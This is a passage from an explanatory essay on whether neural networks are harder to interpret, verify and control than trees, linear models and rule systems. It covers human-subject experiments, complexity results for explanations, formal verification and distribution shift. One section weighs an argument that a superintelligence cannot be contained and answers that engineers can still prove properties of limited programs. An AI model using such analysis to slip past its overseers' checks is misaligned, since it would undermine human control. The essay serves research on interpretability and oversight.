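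### Wentworth's argument about labels

In the loan example, we assume people know what "income" refers to. Wentworth's argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* is about models where we can't assume people know what the terms refer to.

He starts from Pearl's diagram of the season, rain, the sprinkler and the wet, slippery pavement. The mathematics doesn't use these words, so replacing them with random strings leaves every probability the same but makes the diagram much harder to interpret. The same structure could describe sleep, with the season influencing room temperature and exercise, both of which influence sleep quality, which in turn influences the next day's productivity.

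For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting the quantities inside it to things in the world. A typical success with a neural network would be finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees and nothing else. The equivalent for a causal or logical model is working out what a node represents without relying on its label. He thinks people are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because their neurons have no names and people know they don't understand them. Labeling a node "sprinkler" can make people think they understand it when they have never checked.

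One commenter objected that variables have labels because the data do. If a node holds the readings of a rain gauge, its name records how someone measured it, and deleting the name throws away information. This is a good objection for measured variables. It applies to most models of bank or hospital records, where a question about income refers to a column that someone filled in, and to the inputs of a neural network.

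The argument is much stronger for intermediate quantities that the model computes but nobody measured. Ordinary linear models and single decision trees have none. A Bayesian network can have hidden nodes, an evolved program has intermediate results, and a large neural network has enormous numbers of hidden neurons. In all three families, the quantities that training creates start out without names.

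Another exchange concerned what it means to understand a part. Alex Khripin described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is a poor detector, but anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. Wentworth replied that he would call it uninterpretable as a tree detector, since the thing inside it doesn't reliably track trees. Both have a point, because a label can be wrong, as Wentworth fears, even when the calculation behind it is clear. Knowing the calculation is often enough for control, because it lets people foresee failures, as Khripin did.

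### Replies to Wentworth

Several commenters accepted that labels can mislead but argued that probabilistic and logical models have other advantages. Each advantage depends on conditions that are easier to meet in small models than in large ones.

Steven Byrnes, who compared 5 unlabelled parameters with 5,000, thinks it plausible that a probabilistic program needs fewer parameters than a network for the same job. A reply in the same thread says the saving will be large when people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in physics, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model extracts everything there is to learn. The two-parameter epidemic model is an example of the first case, and loan defaults are close to the second. Predicting ordinary text fits neither, since nobody has equations for what people write, and text contains a great deal that a model can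 learn.

A second reply was that inference on a Bayesian network is a known procedure. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference on some huge diagram, they would count it as great progress, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Anyone who uses a Bayesian network already knows that it works this way. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it, but he answered that the diagram itself and a neural network have basically the same structure, since both are circuits that limit which parts can influence which others.

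Let the nodes in Pearl's diagram be A (season), B (sprinkler), C (rain), D (wet) and E (slippery). The only arrow into E comes from D, so once we know D, learning A does not change the probability of E (P(E | D, A) = P(E | D)). We can see this from the arrows without knowing what any letter stands for. The arrows also reduce how many probabilities we must specify. If each variable has two values, a table covering every combination needs 31 probabilities, while the network's five small tables need 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11.

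So labels are only part of what makes the diagram readable. But these benefits depend on having few arrows. A node with 20 two-valued parents needs a table of 1,048,576 rows, and each added arrow can leave fewer statements like the one about A and E true. A program that searches for the diagram that best fits rich data may well return one with many arrows.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, distinguished between understanding a model's structure and knowing the names of its variables. In most systems that learn programs, people design the pieces the programs are built from, and each piece has a meaning. One such system describes data over time by combining pieces for trends, repeating cycles and sudden changes. The system searches for the combination, but the pieces keep their intended meanings, so people can tell from the resulting program whether the data are likely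 to be periodic.

This is an advantage over a hidden neuron, and it exists because someone knew beforehand which pieces the problem would need. Byrnes accepted that small models, such as one that draws handwritten characters, can have this advantage. He doubted that a model of the whole world could, since it would have to cover the usual colour of tyres, rules about what to wear and tricks for solving maths problems, and might be a billion times more complicated. Zhi-Xuan thought the harder question was whether readable pieces limit what a system can do, and guessed that they do for low-level visual patterns but perhaps not for things with parts, such as furniture.

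Bayesian models don't automatically have readable parts. A participant in *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion among users of the statistical software Stan, remarked that Bayesian models can be "utterly opaque" unless their authors write them to be understood, although authors at least have that option. Adding structure to deep learning has drawbacks too. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* argues that weak pressure towards sparse connections or symbolic programs leaves a model about as messy as before, while strong pressure badly impairs it. By its estimate, useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. It still predicts that some intermediate level of pressure could produce a model that is more readable and works well enough to study.

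In the last reply, a commenter imagined converting a deep network into a Bayesian network with a billion nodes, each accurately described in plain English. He guessed that this would close 0.1% to 0.5% of the gap between what people understand now and what they would need to understand to trust such a model with critical decisions. Some arithmetic supports the general idea. Reading a billion labels at one per second, without stopping, would take almost 32 years, and the reader would still not know how the nodes work together.

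*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that changing the method might not make models easier to interpret, because language can describe anything that exists, could exist or could not exist, and a model that predicts text well has to represent that enormous range of things. The essay predicts that any model that predicts text as well as today's large networks will be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its form. It also describes the individual parts of these networks as unusually easy to read. An engineer can copy every weight from a file, while even measuring the strength of a connection in a brain or in brain-like hardware could take a lot of work.

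A program-synthesis researcher in Wentworth's thread replied with working alternatives. One, Deep3, had matched the best character-level language models of its day. Another approximates a complicated model with a decision tree. Someone asked whether a tree that imitated GPT-3 would be readable, and the researcher said that being able to trace a decision back through the tree was already an advantage over neural networks. The questioner agreed that people could trace a single decision but doubted they could predict what the tree would do in new circumstances without running it.

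These are Lipton's two kinds of simulatability again. Traceable decisions would help an auditor understand why a system did something, but would do much less to help an engineer predict what it will do next.

### Experiments on human understanding

Experiments can test whether people are able to use a readable model, and the results are less encouraging than the definitions would lead one to expect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model.

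In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four received price estimates from a model with either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden, with one group for each combination. The two models gave the same rounded estimates for all the ordinary flats, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

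People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its outputs, as the researchers expected. But they followed their model's estimates no more closely than people with the eight-feature model and hidden weights followed theirs. Following it more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate, because on average the model was more accurate than they were.

The test ended with two unusual flats. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high for the last flat, which the researchers had made up with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights moved away from this bad estimate less than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. For the other unusual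 flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference between the two groups in how far they moved from the estimate.

The later experiments suggest that the numbers distracted people. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that a flat was unusual almost removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also looked again at the first two experiments and found that people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's outputs than any other group, including those who saw no weights.

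A linear model with eight weights is about as readable as machine learning models get, but its weights overloaded people in the experiments. However, these participants were members of the public using the model for a short paid task, whereas the doctors who found the asthma rule knew the subject and were looking for faults. The experiments also provide no basis for ranking model families, because every participant who was given a model got a linear one.

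Slack, Friedler and colleagues compared model families in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). They gave 1,000 people decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks, and asked them to work out a model's output for a given input, then its output after a small change to that input. Participants did better with trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks, which supports the common view that neural networks are more opaque. They also did worse as the number of arithmetic operations rose. A network usually takes more operations than a shallow tree, so some of the difference between the families comes from the number of operations.

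The results also depend on what the researchers ask people to do. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard way to measure simulatability. Its survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and separate questions about how the formula behaves when one variable varies over a range. The second kind is closer to what control requires because it covers many inputs at once.

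### XCON, a large system without training data

Hand-written systems have no training data or hidden neurons, so they show the effects of size and interaction alone. The best-documented case is XCON, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' knowledge as rules). John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it around 1980, under the name R1, for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. XCON checked customers' orders for missing components and worked out how to fit the components together.

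Each rule had the form "if these conditions hold, do this", and an engineer could read any of them. By the time Bachant and McDermott described the system's first years of use in *R1 Revisited* (1984), it had grown from several hundred rules to more than 3,000. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. The system still did its job well, but it was becoming harder to change.

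Such a program is hard to read as a whole partly because it chooses which rule to run at each step instead of following a fixed order. It finds every rule whose conditions match the current state and picks one by general preferences, such as favoring the rule with more specific conditions. Suppose one rule puts a disk drive into any free slot, and a newer rule reserves the free slot if the cabinet also holds a tape unit. The newer rule has more specific conditions, so it runs instead of the older one in cabinets with tape units, although nobody has edited the older rule. With 6,200 rules there are about 19 million pairs. Most pairs never compete, but an engineer who adds a rule has to know which ones do.

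Digital responded by rewriting the system in a new language, RIME, which gave the rules more structure. This was possible because the rules were hand-written and people knew what each one was for. XCON is therefore better evidence about how hard a system is to correct than about how opaque it is. Its engineers could still trace what it did with a particular order, and they changed thousands of rules a year while the system stayed in use. Part of the maintenance burden came from new products, which kept requiring new rules. Readable parts didn't make the system easy to maintain, but they let engineers repair it piece by piece, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

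### Wolfram's evolved rules

XCON was large, but Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that even very simple systems can be impossible to explain when a search produces them.

Wolfram works with cellular automata. In its simplest form, a cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells, and a fixed rule determines each new row from the one above it. If a cell's new colour depends on the cell above and that cell's two neighbours, there are eight cases, so the whole rule is a list of eight colours and is easy to apply by hand. In some of Wolfram's models, each position can use either of two rules. He starts from an arbitrary arrangement of these rules and runs a local search that changes one choice at a time. One goal is a pattern that survives for exactly a set number of steps and then dies out.

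This simple search often succeeds. Wolfram can follow every cell in the winning arrangements, but he sees no recognisable mechanism, such as a part that counts the steps. He compares machine learning to building a wall from irregular stones, each used because it happened to fit. He connects this to computational irreducibility, his term for the idea that, for some systems, there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step.

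His models have no hidden layers of weighted sums, no gradient descent and no billions of parameters, yet people still can't explain how the results work. This is good evidence that opacity doesn't require a neural network. It fits the older reports about evolved programs, though the parts of his models are even simpler than a decision tree's questions.

It is much weaker evidence that readable solutions don't exist. The search selected arrangements only for reaching the goal, so it would not have favored a clear one even if there were many. Wolfram's failure to see a mechanism also doesn't prove that there is none, and irreducibility in some simple systems doesn't show that every model produced by a search is irreducible.

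Some neural networks looked like meaningless numbers until someone studied them, which is a reason for caution about calling a system unreadable. As *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* points out, researchers have fully worked out some small networks that "grok", meaning they suddenly begin to solve new cases long after memorising their training examples. In larger networks, researchers have found neurons that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. However, most of the weights in the largest models remain unexplained.

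## How hard it is to compute explanations and guarantees

A program can sometimes answer exact questions about a model that is too big for a person to read. A rejected loan applicant might ask which facts led to the rejection, and a bank might ask whether its model could ever approve someone with no income. If a program can answer such questions quickly, it matters less that people can't read the model. How quickly it can answer depends on the type of model and the exact question.

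### Four ways to ask why

Suppose a model has three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when 3a + 2b + 2c is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 0), the total is 5, so the output is 1. Someone who asks why the output is 1 could mean several things.

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. Here {a, b} is a sufficient reason, because a = 1 and b = 1 already give a total of 5. No single value is enough (a = 1 guarantees a total of only 3), so {a, b} is a smallest sufficient reason.

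A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs whose values can be changed to alter the output. Changing a alone lowers the total to 2 and flips the output, so {a} is a smallest contrastive explanation, and so is {b}. For a rejected applicant, a smallest contrastive explanation would be the least she has to change to be accepted.

Counting completions means fixing some values and counting how many ways of filling in the others give a certain output. With a = 1, there are four ways to fill in b and c, and three of them give an output of 1.

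A Shapley value gives each feature a share of the credit for the output. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This amounts to fixing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how far the output moves when we fix feature i. In the order a, b, c, the average output starts at 1/2, rises to 3/4 and then to 1, and stays there. Over all six orders, a and b each get 1/3 and c gets −1/6.

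The features a and b get equal credit, even though a has the larger weight, because this model outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the three features are 1. The difference between their weights, 3 and 2, never affects the output. Someone who compared the weights could easily miss this.

### Measuring difficulty

With three yes-or-no features, a program can try all eight possible inputs. With 100, there are about 10³⁰ inputs, and trying a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. So computer scientists ask whether there is a method that avoids trying them all.

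A problem is in P if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. For a size of 100, the cube is only a million. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a sudoku, even if finding one is slow. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The coNP-complete problems are the mirror image, in that a program can use a counterexample to quickly check that the answer is no.

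#P covers the matching counting problems, such as how many solutions a sudoku has. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP, and that the hardest problems in #P are harder still. Calling a problem "hard" for a class means that it is at least as difficult as everything in the class.

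*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed using these classes to compare model families. If a question is in P for trees and NP-complete for networks, trees count as more interpretable for that question. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles. In the table of their combined results, "fast" means the problem is in P.

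| Question | One tree | One linear model | Many trees, or many linear models | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions give this output? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
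| What are the Shapley values? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

The last two columns are nearly identical. A bank that replaced a neural network with a random forest would gain nothing on any of these questions in the worst case, although it would gain a lot by moving to a single tree. This is good evidence that the difficulty isn't specific to neural networks.

Answers to questions about neural networks are hard to compute because networks can represent any logical formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y". Connecting such neurons can produce any combination of ands, ors and nots, so a program that quickly answered every question about networks would also quickly solve every logic puzzle. Combining networks by a vote doesn't change this difficulty, because the result is one larger network.

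### Where trees and linear models swap places

Finding a smallest sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the model's prediction, is easy for a linear model but NP-complete for a decision tree, even though people usually regard trees as at least as readable as linear models.

For the linear model, a program ranks the features by how strongly their current values support the output. In the example, a contributes 3, b contributes 2, and c = 0 works against an output of 1. The program adds features from the top of the list until the remaining features can no longer change the output, which happens at {a, b}. Barceló and colleagues prove that if any k features form a sufficient reason, the top k do too, so this method always finds a smallest sufficient reason.

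No such ranking exists for a tree. Suppose a tree approves an applicant. The path to each rejection leaf contains at least one answer that differs from hers. For every such leaf, a sufficient reason must include at least one of her differing answers, because otherwise another applicant who shares the fixed values could reach that leaf. A program can quickly check a proposed set of answers by going through the leaves one by one. Finding the smallest set resembles choosing the fewest people so that every committee in a town has a representative, which is a classic NP-complete problem.

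For a single decision tree, a program can quickly find a reason with no unnecessary answers, though it may not be the shortest. The program starts with all the applicant's answers and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one if the remaining answers still guarantee the output. This is fast because each check on a single tree is fast.

Counting the approved inputs is easier for the tree than for a linear model. If there are 20 yes-or-no features and a path tests five of them, the other 15 can take any values, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 inputs reach its leaf. Adding up these numbers for all the approval leaves gives the total number of approved inputs. A linear model's output depends on whether a sum passes a threshold, and counting the inputs that pass is a version of the knapsack problem in which one counts the selections of items that fit within a weight limit.

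Counting is #P-complete for both linear models and neural networks, so they share a cell in the table, but in practice it is usually much easier for linear models. If the weights are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 and there are 100 features, only 100,001 totals are possible. A program can take the features one at a time and record how many combinations reach each total, which needs about 10 million steps. Barceló and colleagues also show that a fast program can approximate the count as closely as we like for any linear model, but that no fast program can do this for neural networks, under standard assumptions.

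The table also doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues use a finer scale and find that depth affects how hard it is to find the smallest change that flips an output. If a widely held assumption is correct, this problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, at least when the weights have few digits.

### Two linear models against two trees

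Several kinds of question are easy to answer for one linear model but already intractable for two combined. Suppose that each feature indicates whether to include one of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13. The first model outputs yes if the included numbers total at least 16, the second outputs yes if they total at most 16, and the pair outputs yes only if both models do. The pair therefore outputs yes exactly when the included numbers add up to 16. Finding out whether this can ever happen means solving the subset-sum problem, another NP-complete problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. Bassan and colleagues start from this problem in their proof for two linear models.

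It is easy to see that 3 + 13 works when there are only four numbers, but no known method is always fast for 100 very long numbers. Subset-sum is much easier when the numbers are small, so two linear models with short whole-number weights are easier to analyze than the result suggests. The proof of full Σ₂ᵖ difficulty for smallest sufficient reasons needs five linear models.

Trees are easier to combine. If two trees have 256 leaves each, there are 256² = 65,536 ways to pick one leaf from each. Some of these pairs are impossible, for example because one leaf requires a high income and the other a low one. Each remaining pair covers one group of applicants and gives them all the same output, so a program can check every pair. For any fixed number of trees, this makes every question in the table quick to answer except the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for one tree.

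The number of combinations grows quickly, to about 17 million for three trees and about 10⁴⁸¹ for 200. Explanations generally remain hard to compute for ensembles of many small trees. Trees with a single split are an exception, because they add up to one curve per feature. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who want computable explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This makes explanations easier for a program to compute, but a human reader would have to follow longer paths.

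### Small changes to the model or the question

Later results for other readable models are mixed. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds of models made of if-then rules. In a decision list, the first rule that applies determines the output. In a decision set, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and cases to which no rule applies get a default output. Finding a sufficient reason with nothing superfluous is fast for a single decision tree but coNP-hard for a single decision list or set, even if every rule has only a few conditions.

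Rule sets are harder to analyze than decision trees because rules can overlap. Suppose a bank approves people with high incomes, people who have never missed a payment, and people who have missed a payment but found a guarantor. To show that it rejects anyone, we have to find a person who meets none of the rules, in this case someone with a low income, a missed payment and no guarantor. In a tree, we would only have to look for a rejection leaf. With hundreds of overlapping rules, the search can be as hard as the general problem of satisfying a logical formula. This difficulty depends only on the form of the rules, so it is the same whether a person wrote them or an algorithm learned them.

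Explanations can be easier to compute for additive models. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that smallest sufficient reasons and smallest changes are fast to find when every feature has only a few possible values. They are also fast to find for continuous features if each feature's curve is a spline, a smooth curve made from simple pieces. If each curve is a neural network, even finding its lowest point can be hard, which makes both kinds of explanation hard to find.

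The difficulty of computing Shapley values also depends on the model's output. If a spline model predicts a number, such as a price, each feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve minus the curve's average height, which is easy to compute. If the model instead gives a yes or no by comparing the total of the curves' heights to a threshold, one feature's effect depends on how close the other features bring the total to that threshold, and computing Shapley values becomes #P-complete.

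This may also explain an apparent conflict about tree ensembles. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) reports that Shapley values for tree ensembles are fast to compute, but the table lists them as #P-hard. When an ensemble adds up its trees' scores, a program can compute the Shapley values for each tree and add those up too. A majority vote doesn't split up this way. Both results can be right if the first is about summed scores and the second is about votes.

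Marzouk and colleagues also studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Shapley values are hard to compute for these networks even with one hidden layer, but become tractable for any fixed width, however many layers there are. The obstacle here is width, whereas depth made the smallest-change question harder, so the useful way to simplify a network depends on which question someone wants to answer.

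A strict sufficient reason may need nearly all the features, because it must guarantee the output for every possible completion. A looser version requires only that the output stay the same with, say, 70% probability. Surprisingly, for trees this version is harder to compute than the strict one. In the worked example, fixing a = 1 keeps the output at 1 with probability 3/4, but also fixing c = 0 lowers this to 1/2, so {a} qualifies and the larger set {a, c} doesn't. A program that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop too early, since dropping two might work where dropping either one fails. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes the problem as NP-hard even for a single tree.

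They also find that the problem is easier if we average over all inputs and ask which features usually settle the output. Adding features then never makes a set worse, and dropping them one at a time is enough to find a suitable set. This is fast even for neural networks when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, but the result then describes the model's behaviour only on that dataset and guarantees nothing about other inputs.

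Explanations that cover all inputs can also be harder to compute than explanations for one input. If the worked example had another feature, d, with a weight of 0.5, d could matter only when the other weights gave a total of at least 3.5 but less than 4. They never do, so d has no effect despite its weight. With many features, checking whether any combination gives a total in that range is another subset-sum problem. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that the smallest set of features that determines every output is harder to find than a smallest sufficient reason for one input when the model is linear, but easier when it is a tree or a neural network.

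Finally, a sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A second model can limit the requirement to realistic applicants, but Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that explaining the pair is about as hard as explaining the second model. If that model is a neural network, explaining even a single decision tree becomes NP-hard. A bank's decisions can therefore be hard to explain even when it makes them with a simple model, because recognising realistic applicants may take a complicated one.

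### Guarantees for trees and networks

Some of these explanations are already guarantees. A sufficient reason guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. If the smallest change that flips an output involves five features, then no change to four can flip it. Formal verification is the wider practice of proving that a program satisfies a stated property for every input in some range.

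Suppose a bank wants to prove that its model never gives anyone a risk score above 0.8. If the model is a single decision tree, everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so a program can check the score at each leaf that someone can reach. For a tree with 256 leaves, that takes at most 256 comparisons.

In an ensemble that adds up its trees' scores, the sum of each tree's highest leaf can be more than any input can score. Suppose one tree gives 0.5 to people with incomes above $60,000 and 0.1 to everyone else, while another gives 0.6 to people with incomes below $40,000 and 0.2 to everyone else. The two highest leaves add up to 1.1, but nobody can reach both, and the highest score anyone gets is 0.7. If the limit is at least 0.7 but below 1.1, the model stays within it, but adding the highest leaves doesn't prove this. An exact check may have to consider every combination of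 leaves, up to L^K of them for K trees with L leaves each.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) searches for the input nearest to a given one that a tree ensemble classifies differently. It translates the problem into a mixed integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and gives it to a standard solver. The solver's answer is exact, so it proves that every closer input keeps the original prediction. A second, faster method can find altered inputs that fool the model but can't prove that there are none closer.

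Neural networks lead to a similar explosion of cases. A ReLU, a hidden neuron that computes max(0, x), either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Once we know which of these each neuron does, the whole network is a linear model and checking a bound is easy. But 300 hidden neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to. It allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent at first and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), many neurons never need splitting. The solver could verify networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could, including a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

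In the worst case, neither tree ensembles nor neural networks are easier to analyze, because both can encode the same NP-complete logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r". A tree with four leaves can output 1 when that condition holds and 0 when it fails. If we build one such tree for each of 50 conditions and add their outputs, the total can reach 50 only if all the conditions can hold together. In a network, with true as 1 and false as 0, the neuron max(0, r − p − q) outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. The sum of 50 such neurons can reach 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to prove tight bounds on the output of every tree ensemble, or of every network, would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

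How large a model people can verify in practice depends on the property and the range of inputs as well as the number of trees or neurons, so no single size marks the limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems in what is now an annual competition. It covers only networks, so its results don't show whether tree ensembles of equal accuracy would be easier to verify.

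A verifier also needs the property written as a formula. This can be done for "the score never exceeds 0.8", but nobody has a formula for "the chatbot never gives harmful advice". The problem would remain even if the model were readable or easy to verify.

### What undecidability rules out

Some people argue that control is impossible for any sufficiently powerful AI, whatever the method. They start from Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

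The proof rests on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose we had a perfect checker for whether a program ever launches a missile. Given any harmless program P, we could write a program that runs P and then launches a missile. This new program launches a missile if and only if P stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether P stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

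Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply this kind of reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any human in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They assume that the AI will contain a program that includes everything that can run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Strict containment would then require simulating such a program, which they call infeasible in theory and in practice.

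But Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that is right about all programs. We can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that prints "0" and stops will never launch a missile. Engineers can use only programs that come with a proof. The theorem also allows them to use a cautious checker that rejects everything it can't prove safe, though such a checker will reject some harmless programs, which may be a serious drawback.

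The argument also applies to all software. If undecidability made AI uncontrollable, it would make word processors and hand-written rules uncontrollable too. So it gives no reason to think that learned programs are harder to control than other programs, or that neural networks are harder to control than decision trees.

For the models in the table, the obstacle is the amount of computation, not undecidability. A trained tree, linear model or network of fixed size always stops after a limited number of steps. If it has 20 yes-or-no features, a program can test all 1,048,576 inputs and answer any question about its outputs. With 100 features, the same method still works in principle but would take trillions of years.

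Undecidability is more relevant to a system that runs indefinitely, keeps adding to its memory and executes new programs that it writes or receives. A proof about such a system would have to cover code that doesn't exist yet. Designers can limit its memory, its running time or the programs it may execute, and prove something about those limits. Theorems about all programs don't settle the practical question of whether a system with such limits could do the work people want from it.

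### Worst cases and people

The classes in the table describe how difficulty grows in the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues list among the limits of their approach. A particular problem from a hard class can be easy. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees, but a tree with 20 features has only about a million sets of features to check, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Solvers regularly handle much larger NP-complete problems by exploiting patterns in them. So two model families in the same class may differ greatly in difficulty on the models people actually train, and only experiments can show by how much.

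An explanation that can be computed quickly may also mean nothing to the person who receives it. A smallest sufficient reason is useless to an applicant if nobody knows what its features record, and even meaningful numbers can distract people, as in the flat-price experiments. Barceló and colleagues say they don't offer the definitive notion of interpretability, because most definitions depend on human judgment.

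An explanation can be easy to compute but longer than anyone would read, even when the model itself is easy to understand. Suppose a model has 10,000 yes-or-no features and outputs 1 when at least 4,000 of them are 1. Because the model is linear, a program can find a smallest sufficient reason for an output of 1 almost instantly, but that reason lists 4,000 features. Yet the rule that defines the whole model fits in one sentence that anyone can understand.

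## How models behave on unfamiliar and altered inputs

A bank can prove that its model never gives a score above 0.8 without knowing how often the scores are right. Testing the model on held-back data can show how often they are right, but only for applicants like the ones in the training data. In use, models also receive applications from new regions, scans from new hospitals, and inputs altered to cause errors. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift.

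### One question outside the data

Suppose we train each model on eleven points on the line y = 2x, at x = 0, 1, 2, …, 10, and then use it to predict y at x = 20.

| Family | Prediction at x = 20 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 40 | It continues the line |
| Fully grown decision tree | 20 | x = 20 reaches the same leaf as x = 10, where y was 20 |
| Nearest neighbour | 20 | The closest stored example is x = 10 |
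| Random forest of fully grown trees | About 19 | Some trees train on samples that lack x = 10, so they predict 18 or less |
| Gaussian process with a zero mean and a short length scale | About 0, with wide uncertainty | Every example is too far away to count |
| Neural network with ReLUs | Depends on the slope of its last straight piece | The data may not determine that slope |

A Gaussian process is a kernel method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. A common choice of similarity function is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. If ℓ = 1, the similarity between 20 and 10 is e⁻⁵⁰, so the data have practically no effect on the prediction, and the model returns to the mean and uncertainty that its builder assumed before training. With k(x, x′) = xx′ instead, the same method predicts 40. How a kernel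 method extrapolates therefore depends on which kernel it uses.

The neural network could compute f(x) = 2·max(0, x) + c·max(0, x − 10). The second term is zero at every training point, so the network fits the data perfectly for any value of c. At x = 20 it predicts 40 + 10c, which is 20 if c = −2 and 70 if c = 3. As in the earlier example with two equal features, this prediction depends on the random starting weights unless training penalises large weights.

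The right answer depends on where the data came from. If x is the length of a taxi ride at $2 a mile, the linear model is right. If x is the number of bus rides someone takes in a day, at $2 each with a daily cap of $20, the tree and the nearest neighbour are right. The eleven examples fit both cases. But some model families' errors are easier to foresee. Anyone who knows how these models work can tell in advance that a random forest will never predict more than the highest answer in its training data, and that the linear model will keep rising. To find out what a neural network will do, someone has to examine its weights or run it.

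With one feature, a program can flag x = 20 by checking it against the range of the training data. With many features, range checks can miss an unfamiliar input, because each value can be common even when the combination is not. The impossible applicant mentioned earlier, aged 19 with 30 years in the same job, would pass both range checks. Builders therefore want a model's confidence to fall when the whole input is unlike the training data.

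### Confidence far from the data

For common neural networks, the opposite happens far enough from the data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A classifier of this kind computes a score for each class and turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(fᵣ)

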